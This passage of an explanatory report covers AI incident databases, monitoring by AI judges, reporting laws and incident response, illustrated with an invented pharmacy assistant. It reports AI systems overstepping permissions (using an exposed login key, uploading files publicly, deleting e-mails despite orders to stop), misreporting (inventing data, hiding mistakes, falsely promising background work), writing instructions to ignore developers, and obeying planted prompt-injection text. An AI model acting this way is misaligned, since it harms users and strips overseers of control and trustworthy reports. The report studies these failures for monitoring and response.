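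Laboratory rates are also conditional. The competition's 3% applies only once the agent has read a planted instruction. If the pharmacy's agent reads 100,000 documents a day and one in 50,000 contains planted text, it meets two planted instructions a day and, at 3%, obeys one about every 17 days. If the true share is one in a million, it obeys one in a little under a year. The competition's results don't show which share is right for the pharmacy, and that share could change overnight if someone targets the pharmacy.

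Laban and Hayashi's 39% has a similar limitation. They think real conversations probably go worse than their simulations, because their simulated user always eventually supplies enough information. But some customers avoid the loss by putting everything in their first message. Many of these experiments also used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3-mini or open models of the same period, and the companies have since replaced their own models several times.

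Differences between test conditions are likely to hold for longer than the measured rates. All 15 models that Laban and Hayashi tested did worse when the information arrived piece by piece, so the pharmacy has good reason to expect the same from its own assistant. It would have to test that assistant on its customers' questions to find out how much worse it does.

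## Incident databases and production monitoring: how often each mechanism appears

Nobody can yet say which of the five mechanisms is most common. Public databases hold thousands of AI incidents, but they mostly record which product did harm and to whom. Developers can often find the cause in their own logs, but they publish very few counts of each cause.

Counting the public cases would not give the right ranking either, because some mechanisms are much easier to notice. Suppose routing errors at a country's pharmacies cause 2,000 harmful answers a year, while tool misuse causes 50 wrong orders. Customers can't see which model answered them, so only one routing error in 1,000 reaches the news. A wrong charge on a bank card is obvious, so one wrong order in five reaches the news. A database built from the news would then contain two routing errors and ten cases of tool misuse. Tool misuse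 would look five times as common as routing errors, even though routing errors had caused 40 times as many cases.

### Three public records

The AI Incident Database takes most of its cases from news and trade media. Anyone can submit a report, and editors review it, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) explains that the database uses *incident* for a case in which an AI system is implicated in harm or near-harm, *issue* for a harm that might happen, and *variant* for an event that closely resembles a recorded incident. A fault that harms 500 people may therefore be listed as one incident.

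The editor, Daniel Atherton, publishes the number of new incidents every three months:

| Period | Incidents added | Highest number |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 | 1361 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 | 1470 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 | 1618 |

The total has grown since then. The deletion of Matt Shumer's files happened on 10 July but is numbered 1671, so it entered the database after the July cutoff.

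Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that the new batch of incidents partly reflects what he chose to research, so the rise from 109 to 148 does not mean that AI did a third more harm. He noticed reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election, then worked backwards through the local press, and at least 15 of the new incidents concern Kosovo. In the previous quarter, he had searched other Balkan news sources for cases that English-language media had missed. These searches make the database more complete but its growth hard to interpret.

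Longer trends have the same problem. Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that reports of AI incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that by October 2025 the year's count had passed the 2024 total. AI use and press interest in it also grew quickly in those years. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns that the database probably undercounts incidents because it relies on public media, and that its editors keep adding cases to past years.

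The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that draws on a commercial news database. In mid-September 2026 the monitor listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards, roughly eleven times as many as the AI Incident Database had in July. The two totals measure different things, because the monitor also includes hazards, which have not yet harmed anyone. The OECD says incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to get more attention.

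An AI system generates much of the text in the OECD's incident records. The generated text in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* attributes the losses to the model's misreading of "user instructions and permissions". That may be true of some cases, but OpenAI traced several deletions to a variable that pointed to the wrong folder. The record's labels cover the type of harm, the industry and the people affected, but not the technical cause. Its "AI system task" label is "Content generation", although the damage came from commands the model ran.

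The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs a tracker that uses a language model to label cases from the AI Incident Database, so its counts are not independent of that database. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites the tracker's figures for March 2026, when the database contained 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, or about four reports per incident. MIT's labels for causes record whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. A drifted model, a misrouted question and an accidental deletion can therefore all get the same labels: AI, unintentional, after deployment.

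### Why news reports seldom identify the mechanism

A journalist can interview a victim, read a lawsuit and look at screenshots, but can't inspect a router's settings. News-based records are therefore much better evidence of harm than of its cause. They work best for harms that victims can recognise and want to talk about.

Incident databases also contain many cases in which the AI system did not malfunction. Of Atherton's 148 new incidents, 27 involve scams, 25 political influence and 12 sexual images or abuse. In most of these 64 cases, a person used AI to deceive or abuse somebody. Some could count as guardrail gaps if the developer could feasibly have prevented them, but news reports rarely contain enough information to judge that.

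Even the 11 cases that Atherton groups under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse are of different kinds. In one, an agent tried to delete a Meta employee's e-mails despite her commands to stop, which looks like tool misuse. In another, criminals used a language model to run ransomware. In a third, Meta's support bot reportedly helped people take over well-known Instagram accounts. The bot may have reset passwords without authority, obeyed planted text or lacked an identity check, and each of these causes would need a different fix.

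None of the first 122 titles in the batch describes a request that reached the wrong model or server. Anthropic did misroute requests in 2025, but nobody outside the company could have identified misrouting as the cause, and no single user had a striking incident to report.

Delays in reporting and diagnosis also distort the record. The AI Incident Database charts how long each incident took to reach the press. A mechanism that takes investigators a year to recognise will be rare among recent recorded cases even if it is common in practice.

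### What the classification schemes sort on

Experts can try to add the missing causes afterwards. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, describe a scheme for the AI Incident Database called Goals, Methods and Failures. Annotators start with what they know and work towards what they have to infer:

1. They label the system's goal, such as translation, which news reports nearly always reveal.
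2. They look up earlier incidents with the same goal and see how those systems worked.
3. They use this and their technical knowledge to infer which methods the system probably used.
4. They infer the likely technical causes from incidents with similar goals and methods.

Annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential" and link it to a passage in the reports. This is a sensible way to handle incomplete evidence, but an early mistake can spread. If annotators wrongly blame biased training data for the first ten chatbot incidents, they may be quicker to blame it for the eleventh.

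In the first trial, on 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were only "potential". The share was probably higher for technical causes. The average incident had 1.20 labels for goals, 2.43 for methods and 3.78 for causes, so if every goal label was "known", only about 39% of the remaining labels were.

Coverage has also been low. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that 188 of more than 750 incidents had such labels. In 2026 *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* still found that most records contained only basic details. Annotators can add labels to the scheme, so it could include all five mechanisms. They could confuse the existing label "concept drift" with policy drift, but it normally means that the world has changed since the model's training.

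Two other lists sort failures by different questions. In April 2025 Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, published a list of failure modes for agents. It asks whether each one threatens security or safety, and whether it is new to agents or already existed in other AI systems. Vinay, also at Microsoft but writing independently, sorts fifteen failure modes by where they arise: in the model's reasoning, in its input and context, or in the software around it. The closest matches to the five mechanisms are only approximate:

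| Mechanism | Microsoft's list for agents | Vinay's list |
|---|---|---|
| Policy drift | No close match | Conflicting instructions, lost context |
| Context data leakage | Insufficient isolation, incorrect permissions | Prompt injection, in part |
| Tool misuse | Excessive agency, misinterpreted instructions | Invalid tool calls, ignored task constraints |
| Routing error | No close match | Cost-driven degradation |
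| Guardrail gap | Bypassed human approval | Violated business rules |

Several of Vinay's modes fit none of the five mechanisms, including hallucination, overconfidence, self-contradiction and the failure of an outside tool after a correct call. Conversely, none of Vinay's fifteen headings covers a leak without an attacker, such as Asana's, or a behaviour change after an update, though the abstract mentions "version drift".

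Some categories also cover several mechanisms. Vinay's category of cost-driven degradation includes switching to a weaker model, which can be a routing error, and cutting text from the context, which can cause policy drift. Prompt injection can trigger either data leakage or tool misuse. An analyst therefore cannot convert the number of cases in each category into a count of mechanisms without rereading the cases.

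### The 705 failures in open models

The most careful count of causes covers people who run language models on their own computers. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected all 5,302 issues in the official GitHub repositories of the open model families DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen. A search for words such as "error" and "crash" left 2,176. Researchers read these and removed feature requests, duplicates and unconfirmed failures, which left 705.

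Two people independently labelled the symptom and the cause of each failure, and a senior researcher settled disagreements. Agreement between the two labellers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was above 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This shows that they applied the categories consistently, but it doesn't show whether the categories were right.

About 45% of the failures came from the user's hardware and software environment, for example an incompatible version of a library. Another quarter came from the user's configuration. Yu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty lies in setup and deployment instead of the model. This is less clear for wrong output than for crashes:

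| Cause | Crashes (431) | Wrong output (239) |
|---|---|---|
| Environment and infrastructure | 53% | 29% |
| User's configuration or usage | 24% | 29% |
| Damaged files or number formats | 11% | 15% |
| Defects in the model's software | 8% | 26% |
| Unknown | 4% | 0% |

The study's "wrong output" is mostly garbled text, endless repetition and answers that stop too early, so it does not measure how often models produce harmful content. Someone who receives fluent but dangerous medical advice may not notice, and probably wouldn't file a bug report containing the word "crash".

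The choice of categories also makes this conclusion more likely. None of the broad causes covers what the model learned in training, so there is no obvious category for a model that has learned a wrong dose. The finding therefore shows that people who install models struggle with the software, but it gives little reason to think that the model itself is rarely at fault when a hosted chatbot harms someone.

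Yu and colleagues argue that their results are relevant to commercial models because those models use similar architectures and software. That is plausible for some faults, such as Anthropic's compiler bug of 2025. But customers of a hosted service never install its libraries, so they mostly avoid the study's largest category of failures. The company's engineers handle those failures instead, and probably fix many of them before release.

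The study also shows that a problem's share of reports can rise while the number of reports about it falls. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, wrong output rose from 14.0% to 29.4% of the reported failures, but the total number of reports fell by 68%. For every 100 reports about Llama 2, there were 32 about Llama 3, and the number involving wrong output fell from 14 to about nine. Its share rose mainly because reports of other problems fell faster. A database of AI incidents could show the same pattern if developers fixed crashes and leaks sooner than bad advice.

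### AI judges that read real conversations

A developer can look for failures without waiting for complaints. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI used reasoning models as judges of past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allowed this:

1. The judges look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse.
2. They consider whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, and quote their evidence.
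3. They group similar problems to find patterns.

Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI uses mood only to decide which conversations to examine. Using it as a reward could encourage flattery.

The judges found several problems that would rarely become public complaints. In one conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background, then admitted that it couldn't. In another, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data. ChatGPT wrote a macro that removed whole rows, without asking what the user meant or suggesting a backup, and the user ran it and reported losing everything. An operator would want to know how often this kind of failure happens.

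Sometimes the user had no reason to complain. One asked ChatGPT to rewrite messages begging another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams, and ChatGPT did so. The possible victim was the other person, who would never see the conversation. The judge found it only because the messages sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls a "fortunate catch".

Doubling the chance of a breach makes the search more efficient, but most breaches may still be elsewhere. If a share $s$ of all conversations has a worsening mood, and breaches are twice as common in these, then they contain this share of all the conversations with breaches:

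$$\frac{2s}{2s + (1-s)} = \frac{2s}{1+s}$$

If the mood worsens in 10% of conversations, the search covers only about 18% of conversations with breaches. It would cover half only if the mood worsened in a third of all conversations. Sheahan does not give the share of conversations in which the mood worsens or the underlying rate of breaches, so the doubling does not show how often ChatGPT breaks its rules.

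The method is also better at finding some mechanisms than others. Without being told what to look for, the judges found known differences between models, such as GPT-5's cooler tone compared with GPT-4o's. They could help detect policy drift after an update if the drift upsets users. Flattery often pleases users, so this search might have missed much of what went wrong in April 2025. It might also miss a data leak. If the pharmacy's assistant shows a customer a stranger's prescription, the person harmed isn't in the conversation, and the customer may be more curious than annoyed. If a question goes to the wrong server, the judge can see the poor answer but not the routing error that caused it.

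The results also depend on the model used as the judge. OpenAI tested its judges on conversations that contained more bad behaviour than normal traffic, and compared their severity scores with those of human experts. GPT-5 did better than the older reasoning model o3, which did better than o1. If a company switches to a better judge, it may find more breaches even though its chatbot hasn't changed. To measure a trend, it would need to run the new judge on old conversations too.

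The user's reaction may also influence the judge, which could explain part of the doubling. A message such as "You've deleted everything!" signals an error that the judge might miss if the user had stayed calm. OpenAI could test this by removing users' reactions from both kinds of conversation and having people look for breaches without knowing which kind they were reading.

### OpenAI's six misalignment reports

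Findings from judges and logs reach the public only if the company publishes them. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI introduced a procedure for this in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, soon after facing criticism for not disclosing the DSEwiki incident. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and that it had often waited until it could combine several cases in one report.

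Any OpenAI employee can now flag a case, and safety and alignment staff decide how to handle it. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026). Employees who disagree with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leaders. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* adds that complex cases have no fixed timetable. The Hugging Face breach would have counted as complex, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), so the most serious incidents may take the longest to be published.

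OpenAI published six reports with the framework. Most of them fit tool misuse, though two also resemble data leakage:

| Behaviour | Nearest mechanism |
|---|---|
| An unreleased model wrote instructions into its own summaries, including to ignore developer messages | Policy drift, loosely |
| Models hid mistakes and invented missing data during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol | Policy drift, loosely |
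| A model used an exposed login key without permission, then made up the figures it couldn't get | Tool misuse |
| Models uploaded files to public sites, in one case to cite the file as a source | Tool misuse, possibly data leakage |
| Models used an internal software store as a message board | Tool misuse |
| Agents shared a workbook through public sites, although their task allowed only local files | Tool misuse, possibly data leakage |

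OpenAI warned that its reports do not show how often misalignment occurs, so they cannot establish that tool misuse causes two thirds of its failures. The reports are only a first set, and OpenAI had acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders revealed them, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. The framework also covers only certain mechanisms, which CBS News describes as models acting without authorisation, coordinating with each other or evading oversight. A cache that mixes up two customers' data involves none of these, so reports that followed the framework perfectly would still omit it.

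The reports also show that a company can take months to find such behaviour. In October 2025, a model uploaded a file so that it could cite it, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI discovered this about seven months later, on 25 May 2026, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, and a target of six or 12 business days cannot shorten that kind of delay.

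### What the law requires companies to report

Companies choose whether to follow a voluntary framework, but some reporting is becoming compulsory:

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 1 January 2026 |
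| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | In practice, 2 December 2027 at the earliest |

The last date depends on the EU's rules for high-risk systems, which determine who must report under Article 73. An amending law of July 2026 postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A pharmacy's chat assistant might not count as high-risk.

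The EU's fairly broad definition of a serious incident includes death or serious harm to health that an AI system causes directly or indirectly, serious damage to property, and breaches of fundamental rights. Dangerous advice about stopping a medicine could therefore qualify. Under Article 73, however, the reporting deadline depends on when the provider learns of the incident and finds at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused it. A leaked record or a deleted database is easier to connect to a system than a slightly worse answer from the wrong server, so routing errors will probably be scarce in these reports too.

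California's definition is much narrower. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers injuries or deaths after somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights, or after a developer loses control of a model. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. ChatGPT's flattery, Anthropic's misrouted requests and the deletion of a customer's files would fall outside this definition.

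California also exempts companies' reports from its public records law. From 2027, its Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, combined information from them, once a year. Researchers may learn how many critical incidents developers reported, but they can count how often each mechanism appears only if the office sorts the reports by technical cause.

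## Response practice: tracing one harmful output to its cause

A regulator can count incidents by technical cause only if somebody has traced each one, and tracing often starts from a single bad answer. Suppose a customer of the invented pharmacy writes that her blood pressure tablets make her dizzy and asks whether she should stop taking them. The assistant replies, "Yes, stop taking them today." Stopping some of these drugs suddenly is dangerous. She shows the answer to a pharmacist, who reports it. The staff don't yet know whether an update changed the assistant's behaviour, the wrong model answered, or the software put another patient's notes into the context.

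### The order of work

Three guides cover much of what the staff should do next: Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), and OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025). The coalition is a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open, and OWASP is a non-profit that publishes advice on software security. Combining their advice gives roughly this order:

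1. **Contain.** The pharmacy sends every question about stopping a medicine to a human pharmacist, and someone phones the customer.
2. **Preserve.** Staff copy the logs, prompts and settings before anyone edits them.
3. **Reproduce.** They replay the saved request many times, with a simulated ordering system so that no replay can place a real order.
4. **Isolate.** They change parts of the system and see which changes affect the rate of harmful answers.
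5. **Repair.** They remove the cause, or add a check that stops its effects.
6. **Watch.** They keep checking answers after the repair.

All three guides recommend assigning roles in advance, acting before the cause is known, and testing the repaired system. Andrea Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, recommends acting early because it can take weeks to understand why an AI system failed. Brennen, who works at In-Q-Tel, an investor in technology for US security agencies, recommends that every system have a plan for that period before deployment. Microsoft wants at least one containment measure that staff can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident.

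The guides differ on whether to contain the harm or preserve the evidence first. Microsoft advises stopping the harm first and investigating in parallel, while the Coalition for Secure AI advises making forensic copies before containment. The order matters because containment can destroy evidence. For an assistant with memory, the coalition's containment measures include resetting the memory and purging the conversation history. If a false note in the memory caused the bad advice, the reset would delete it. The pharmacy can avoid most of the conflict by redirecting questions before they reach the assistant, which leaves the assistant unchanged. If that is impossible and copying would take hours, stopping the harm should come first.

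Containment can also make the problem worse. For a simple chatbot, the coalition suggests lowering the temperature, which makes "stop taking them" rarer if it is an unlikely answer but more common if it is the model's most likely one.

Nobody attacked the pharmacy, but much of the published advice is about attacks. OWASP's guidance for specific events covers attacks on AI systems, their supply chains and model providers. In an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, Brennen and her colleagues found that 95% involved no attacker. Those incidents predate today's chatbots, but ChatGPT's flattery and GPT-5.6 Sol's file deletions didn't involve an attacker either. In May 2026, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) presented a plan by NIST, the US standards institute, to fill this gap with separate recommendations on misuse and malfunction, including flattery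 and the encouragement of self-harm.

### Do the guides shorten incidents?

The evidence that troubleshooting guides speed up incident resolution is weak. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers resolved incidents faster when they had a guide. But engineers tend to write guides for faults they have seen before, which are probably quicker to fix anyway. Automatic alerts also often link to a guide, so it is hard to separate the guide's benefit from the alert's.

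Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, report that sorting incidents by cause helped their team at Microsoft choose repairs that sped up recovery. About 74% of the 156 severe incidents they studied returned the same general server error. Only 14.5% of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues analysed involved invalid output. Both studies are therefore mainly about outages and delays rather than fluent answers that endanger a patient.

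*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks response playbooks third for cost-effectiveness, but the ranking doesn't show that any playbook has shortened an incident. Researchers could test this more directly by giving several teams the same logs with a planted fault, letting half of them use a playbook, and measuring how long each team takes to find the right cause.

The need for better methods is clearer. In Chen and colleagues' data, incidents in generative AI services took about 72% longer to resolve than those in other cloud services. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of them, compared with 13.7% of incidents in the other services.

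### What to save, and why

The staff need enough information to reconstruct what the model received and what the software did with its answer:

| What to save | Why |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings such as temperature | OpenAI gave two versions of GPT-6 Luna the same name in October 2026 |
| System prompt, as the model received it | A line that xAI blamed for Grok's posts was missing from its published prompts |
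| Full context, including memory and summaries | Claude Code lost the reasons for its earlier decisions, though the user could still see the conversation |
| Retrieved documents, with their versions, owners and labels | A label would have shown that Copilot was summarising e-mails it should have skipped |
| Routing decision and the server that answered | Anthropic's misrouted requests looked like a random decline in quality |
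| Tool calls, with arguments, results and permissions | Replit's agent could reach live data despite an instruction to freeze the code |
| Classifier scores, thresholds and any action that followed | The Raines claim that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages, so the missing step may have come after detection |
| The raw answer, its time and an identifier for the request | A replay may give a different answer, and the identifier links logs from different systems |

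The Coalition for Secure AI's list of log fields includes many of these, but no separate field for the routing decision. A team that copied the list exactly would record the model's name and version, which wouldn't have revealed Anthropic's 2025 routing fault because the misrouted requests still went to Sonnet 4.

The pharmacy may also have to collect the record from several companies, since one supplier may run the router, another the model and a third the ordering system. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists logging across distributed infrastructure among the unsolved problems. A shared request identifier helps only if every supplier stores it.

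The staff must be able to run the old model as well as record its name. If the supplier withdraws that version next month, the staff can no longer test whether the new one made a difference. The pharmacy should find out how long old versions stay available and run the comparison before this one is withdrawn.

Staff may want to use a language model to search the logs. The coalition warns that attackers can target such tools too. If a planted instruction in a supplier's leaflet misled the assistant, the same text is now in the log and could mislead the model that reads it. That model should therefore run in an isolated environment, without access to e-mail or live orders.

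### Telling the mechanisms apart

The symptom alone rarely identifies the cause. Chen and colleagues found that one symptom could have several causes, and that unexpected output could come from faulty hardware, wrong settings, defective code or misuse. The documented cases suggest the following signs and tests:

| Mechanism | First sign | Who is affected | Test that separates it | Safeguard that usually fails | Quickest containment | Lasting repair |
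|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy drift | Many users notice a new habit after a change | Users of the changed version | Replay the same context with the old and new weights, prompt and settings | Launch tests that don't measure the habit | Roll back the change | Remove the faulty reward or instruction, and test for the habit |
| Context data leakage | A stranger's details appear in an answer | The owner of the data, who may not be in the conversation | Find the item in the saved context and compare its owner with the reader | Permission, label or destination checks | Switch off the connection that supplies the data | Check every record's owner and limit where data can go |
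| Tool misuse | Files vanish, or an unexpected edit appears | The account holder, and sometimes outsiders | Compare the logged call with the request and the permissions | Written instructions to the agent | Remove the agent's write access | Narrow permissions, separate test data and protected backups |
| Routing error | Some users complain while others see nothing wrong | Users sent to the wrong model or server, often repeatedly | Compare similar requests by model and server | Quality tests that bypass the router | Send requests to a model or server known to work | Correct the rule and test it with requests whose destination is known |
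| Guardrail gap | A family, journalist or tester finds harm that no alert caught | People whose language, product or situation the check misses | See whether the check ran, what it scored and what followed | The check, or the response to its warning | Restrict the feature everywhere it is available | Extend the check, change the rule or attach an action to the score |

The evidence is better for some rows than for others. The routing row relies heavily on Anthropic's account of 2025. The leakage row draws partly on attacks that researchers demonstrated, so its "first sign" may never appear in a real theft, where the data leaves without the user noticing.

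The staff should start with tests that need only the log, because these take minutes. In the customer's case, the log shows her own record, the correct leaflet, the intended model and server, and no tool calls. The output check ran but had no category for advice about stopping medicines. That is a guardrail gap, but it doesn't explain why the assistant gave the advice.

Drift is now the main suspected cause, and there are two recent changes to examine. On Monday the pharmacy added a system prompt instruction to begin with a direct answer. On Wednesday it installed a new version of the model.

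### When two changes cause one fault

The staff replay the customer's saved request 50 times with each combination of prompt and model, and count the answers that tell her to stop:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| **Old prompt** | 1 of 50 (2%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |
| **New prompt** | 2 of 50 (4%) | 14 of 50 (28%) |

Suppose instead that two teams work separately. One restores the old prompt on the live system, sees harmful answers fall from 14 to 2, and blames the prompt. The other restores the old model, sees the same fall, and blames the model. Both tests are sound, but each shows only that the high rate depends on the change that team reversed, not that the change was enough by itself to cause it.

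The full table shows that neither was. The new prompt produced only two harmful answers with the old model, and the new model produced only two with the old prompt. If the two effects simply added up, the combination would give about 6% harmful answers: the original 2%, plus two points for each change. The excess over that sum is called the interaction:

$$I = p_{\text{both}} - p_{\text{prompt}} - p_{\text{model}} + p_{\text{neither}} = 0.28 - 0.04 - 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.22$$

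The interaction of 22 percentage points is about 2.9 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The differences between one and two harmful answers are far too small to support any conclusion.

A plausible explanation is that the old model usually referred such questions to a pharmacist, regardless of the prompt's style instructions. The new model follows instructions more closely, so it gave the direct answer the prompt called for. The staff could test this by keeping the new model and changing the line to "begin with a direct answer, except on questions about stopping a medicine."

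Other results would have pointed to other causes:

| Neither change | New prompt only | New model only | Both changes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 14 | The fault needs both changes |
| 1 | 14 | 1 | 14 | The prompt is enough by itself |
| 1 | 14 | 14 | 14 | Either change is enough by itself |
| 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | The cause is elsewhere, perhaps in the leaflet |

If either change is enough by itself to cause the harmful output, a team that reverts only its own change would still see the output and wrongly conclude that its change was not a cause. The same can happen when engineers remove prompt lines one at a time.

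For a fair comparison, every replay should use the same saved context, and the staff should run the combinations in random order. A pharmacist should judge the answers without knowing which combination produced them. The staff should also repeat the test with other medicines and wordings, because 200 replays of one question give little evidence about how the system answers others.

The number of combinations doubles with each additional change. Five changes give 32 combinations, or 1,600 replays at 50 replays per combination. That is still feasible when the answer is short. If interactions among three or more changes are negligible, a well-chosen half of the 32 combinations is enough to separate the effects of single changes and pairs.

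The pharmacy should record both changes as contributing causes. Incident statistics often allow only one cause per incident. When an incident had several, Ranganathan and colleagues counted the one that appeared first in its summary, while Chen and colleagues counted the most prominent. Such rules keep the categories simple, but the pharmacy's incident could be classified under "prompt" or "model" depending on which team wrote the summary.

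Undoing one change also doesn't fully fix the problem. Two harmful answers in 50 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. Even the old prompt and old model produced one harmful answer, so the assistant may have been giving this advice occasionally for months. A rollback would remove most of the recent increase, but the pharmacy still needs a check for advice about stopping medicines.

### Privacy and investigation

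The staff could run these replays only because the pharmacy had stored the customer's conversation. A log that detailed would also contain other customers' questions about pregnancy, depression and HIV. OWASP recommends logging users' prompts as evidence but warns that storing them can raise privacy concerns.

There are good arguments for deleting conversations quickly. Nobody can steal or misuse a conversation that no longer exists. A detailed log copies data out of the systems that protect it, so if the assistant shows one patient another's record, the log holds a further copy. HD Moore's experiment with fake secrets showed that strangers can obtain data sent to AI services, even when a supplier has promised not to keep it. Customers who expect staff to read their questions may not ask whether their tablets are safe to take with illegal drugs.

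The main argument for keeping more is that harm can be discovered late. OpenAI discovered one model's unauthorised upload about seven months after it happened, when a log that kept conversations for only 30 days would no longer have covered it. An injured customer may also need the record, because without it the pharmacy can deny that its assistant gave the advice. Deleting everything quickly protects customers' privacy, but it also benefits the company by removing evidence of its mistakes.

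Microsoft recommends settling this conflict before an incident, with compromises on both sides. The pharmacy could, for example, delete the text of conversations after 30 days but keep the model versions, document identifiers, routing decisions and classifier scores for a year. At 20,000 conversations a day, it would then hold the text of 600,000 conversations instead of 7.3 million. After the text was deleted, investigators could still find a misrouted request or a check that never ran, but they couldn't tell whether the answer was harmful. The technical record is also somewhat sensitive, since the identifier of a leaflet on HIV drugs reveals something about the person who asked.

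The pharmacy could also exempt a conversation from deletion when a customer complains about it or a classifier flags it. This preserves the most obviously useful evidence while exposing few customers' conversations, but it misses harm that nobody noticed, such as a slightly wrong dose in a reassuring answer. A small random sample, kept longer with customers' consent, would catch some of these cases, though customers who consent may ask different questions from those who refuse.

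Removing names from the logs can remove evidence of the cause, for example when the memory store confuses customers with the same surname. The pharmacy could instead encrypt the full text, require two people to approve each viewing, and record who looked and why. This protects against curious employees, but less well against someone who steals the encryption keys, so the text should still have a deletion date.

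### Repair in stages

Microsoft divides the repair of an AI system into three stages, because a quick measure can stop most of the harm long before anyone has corrected the cause:

| Stage | Time | At the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the immediate harm | First hour | Send questions about stopping a medicine to a pharmacist |
| Widen the protection | Next 24 hours | Search the logs for similar advice, contact the customers who received it, and cover questions about changing a dose |
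| Fix the source | Days or weeks | Rewrite the prompt, test it with the new model, and add medication advice to the output check |

Each stage should have an owner and written conditions for starting and finishing it. Otherwise the last stage may never happen, because the complaints have stopped and everybody has other work. A quick remedy may not correct the cause. Of the severe incidents Chen and colleagues analysed, code bugs caused 21.5%, but engineers resolved only 7.6% by changing code and 15.2% by rollback. Rollback is a sensible way to restore a service quickly, provided someone later corrects the code.

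Searching for similar cases is also hard on the people who do it. Someone looking for missed suicide warnings may read hundreds of distressing conversations in a day. Microsoft recommends rotating staff and scheduling breaks, and accepts that this reduces the team's capacity.

### Why blocking known inputs is a stopgap

In the first hour, the pharmacy may have no better option than to block phrases such as "should I stop taking". But another customer may write "can I come off these?" or "what if I just skip them from now on?" Suppose 150 customers a day ask whether to stop a medicine, and the list of blocked phrases catches 80% of them. The other 30 still reach the assistant. If it gives harmful advice 28% of the time, it tells about eight people a day to stop a medicine.

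Microsoft says such lists won't work as a permanent solution because adversaries adapt to them. The pharmacy's customers get past the list without trying to, because they ask the same question in different words. Adding more phrases catches more of these variations, but it also blocks harmless questions, such as whether to stop an antibiotic when the prescribed course is over. Microsoft's repairs to Copilot had a similar weakness, since researchers kept finding new ways to extract data after it had closed the earlier ones.

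### Why a repair needs a watch period

A single clean test after a repair proves little, just like a single clean replay. To be 95% confident that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is harmful, the staff need about 3,000 clean answers to relevant questions, ten times as many as for one in 100. At 150 such questions a day, this takes 20 days. If the reviewers recognise only 80% of harmful answers, the staff need about 3,750 answers, or 25 days. The pharmacy should therefore end the monitoring after a set number of relevant answers, not on a fixed date. Until then, a pharmacist can read each of these answers before the customer sees it.

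Monitoring after a repair also has to cover the conditions in which the fault might return. Claude Code's clearing bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, and Anthropic's routing error became much worse after a routine change to load balancing. Monitoring only short conversations over a quiet weekend would have been a poor test for either. Microsoft recommends testing a repair under varied conditions and agreeing in advance on the criteria for ending the monitoring.

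A fault can also disappear for reasons unrelated to the repair. In Chen and colleagues' study, 19.7% of the severe incidents ended when the service recovered automatically. The pharmacy's harmful answers could therefore stop on the day of the repair by coincidence. Replaying the saved request with and without the repair gives better evidence of whether the repair worked.

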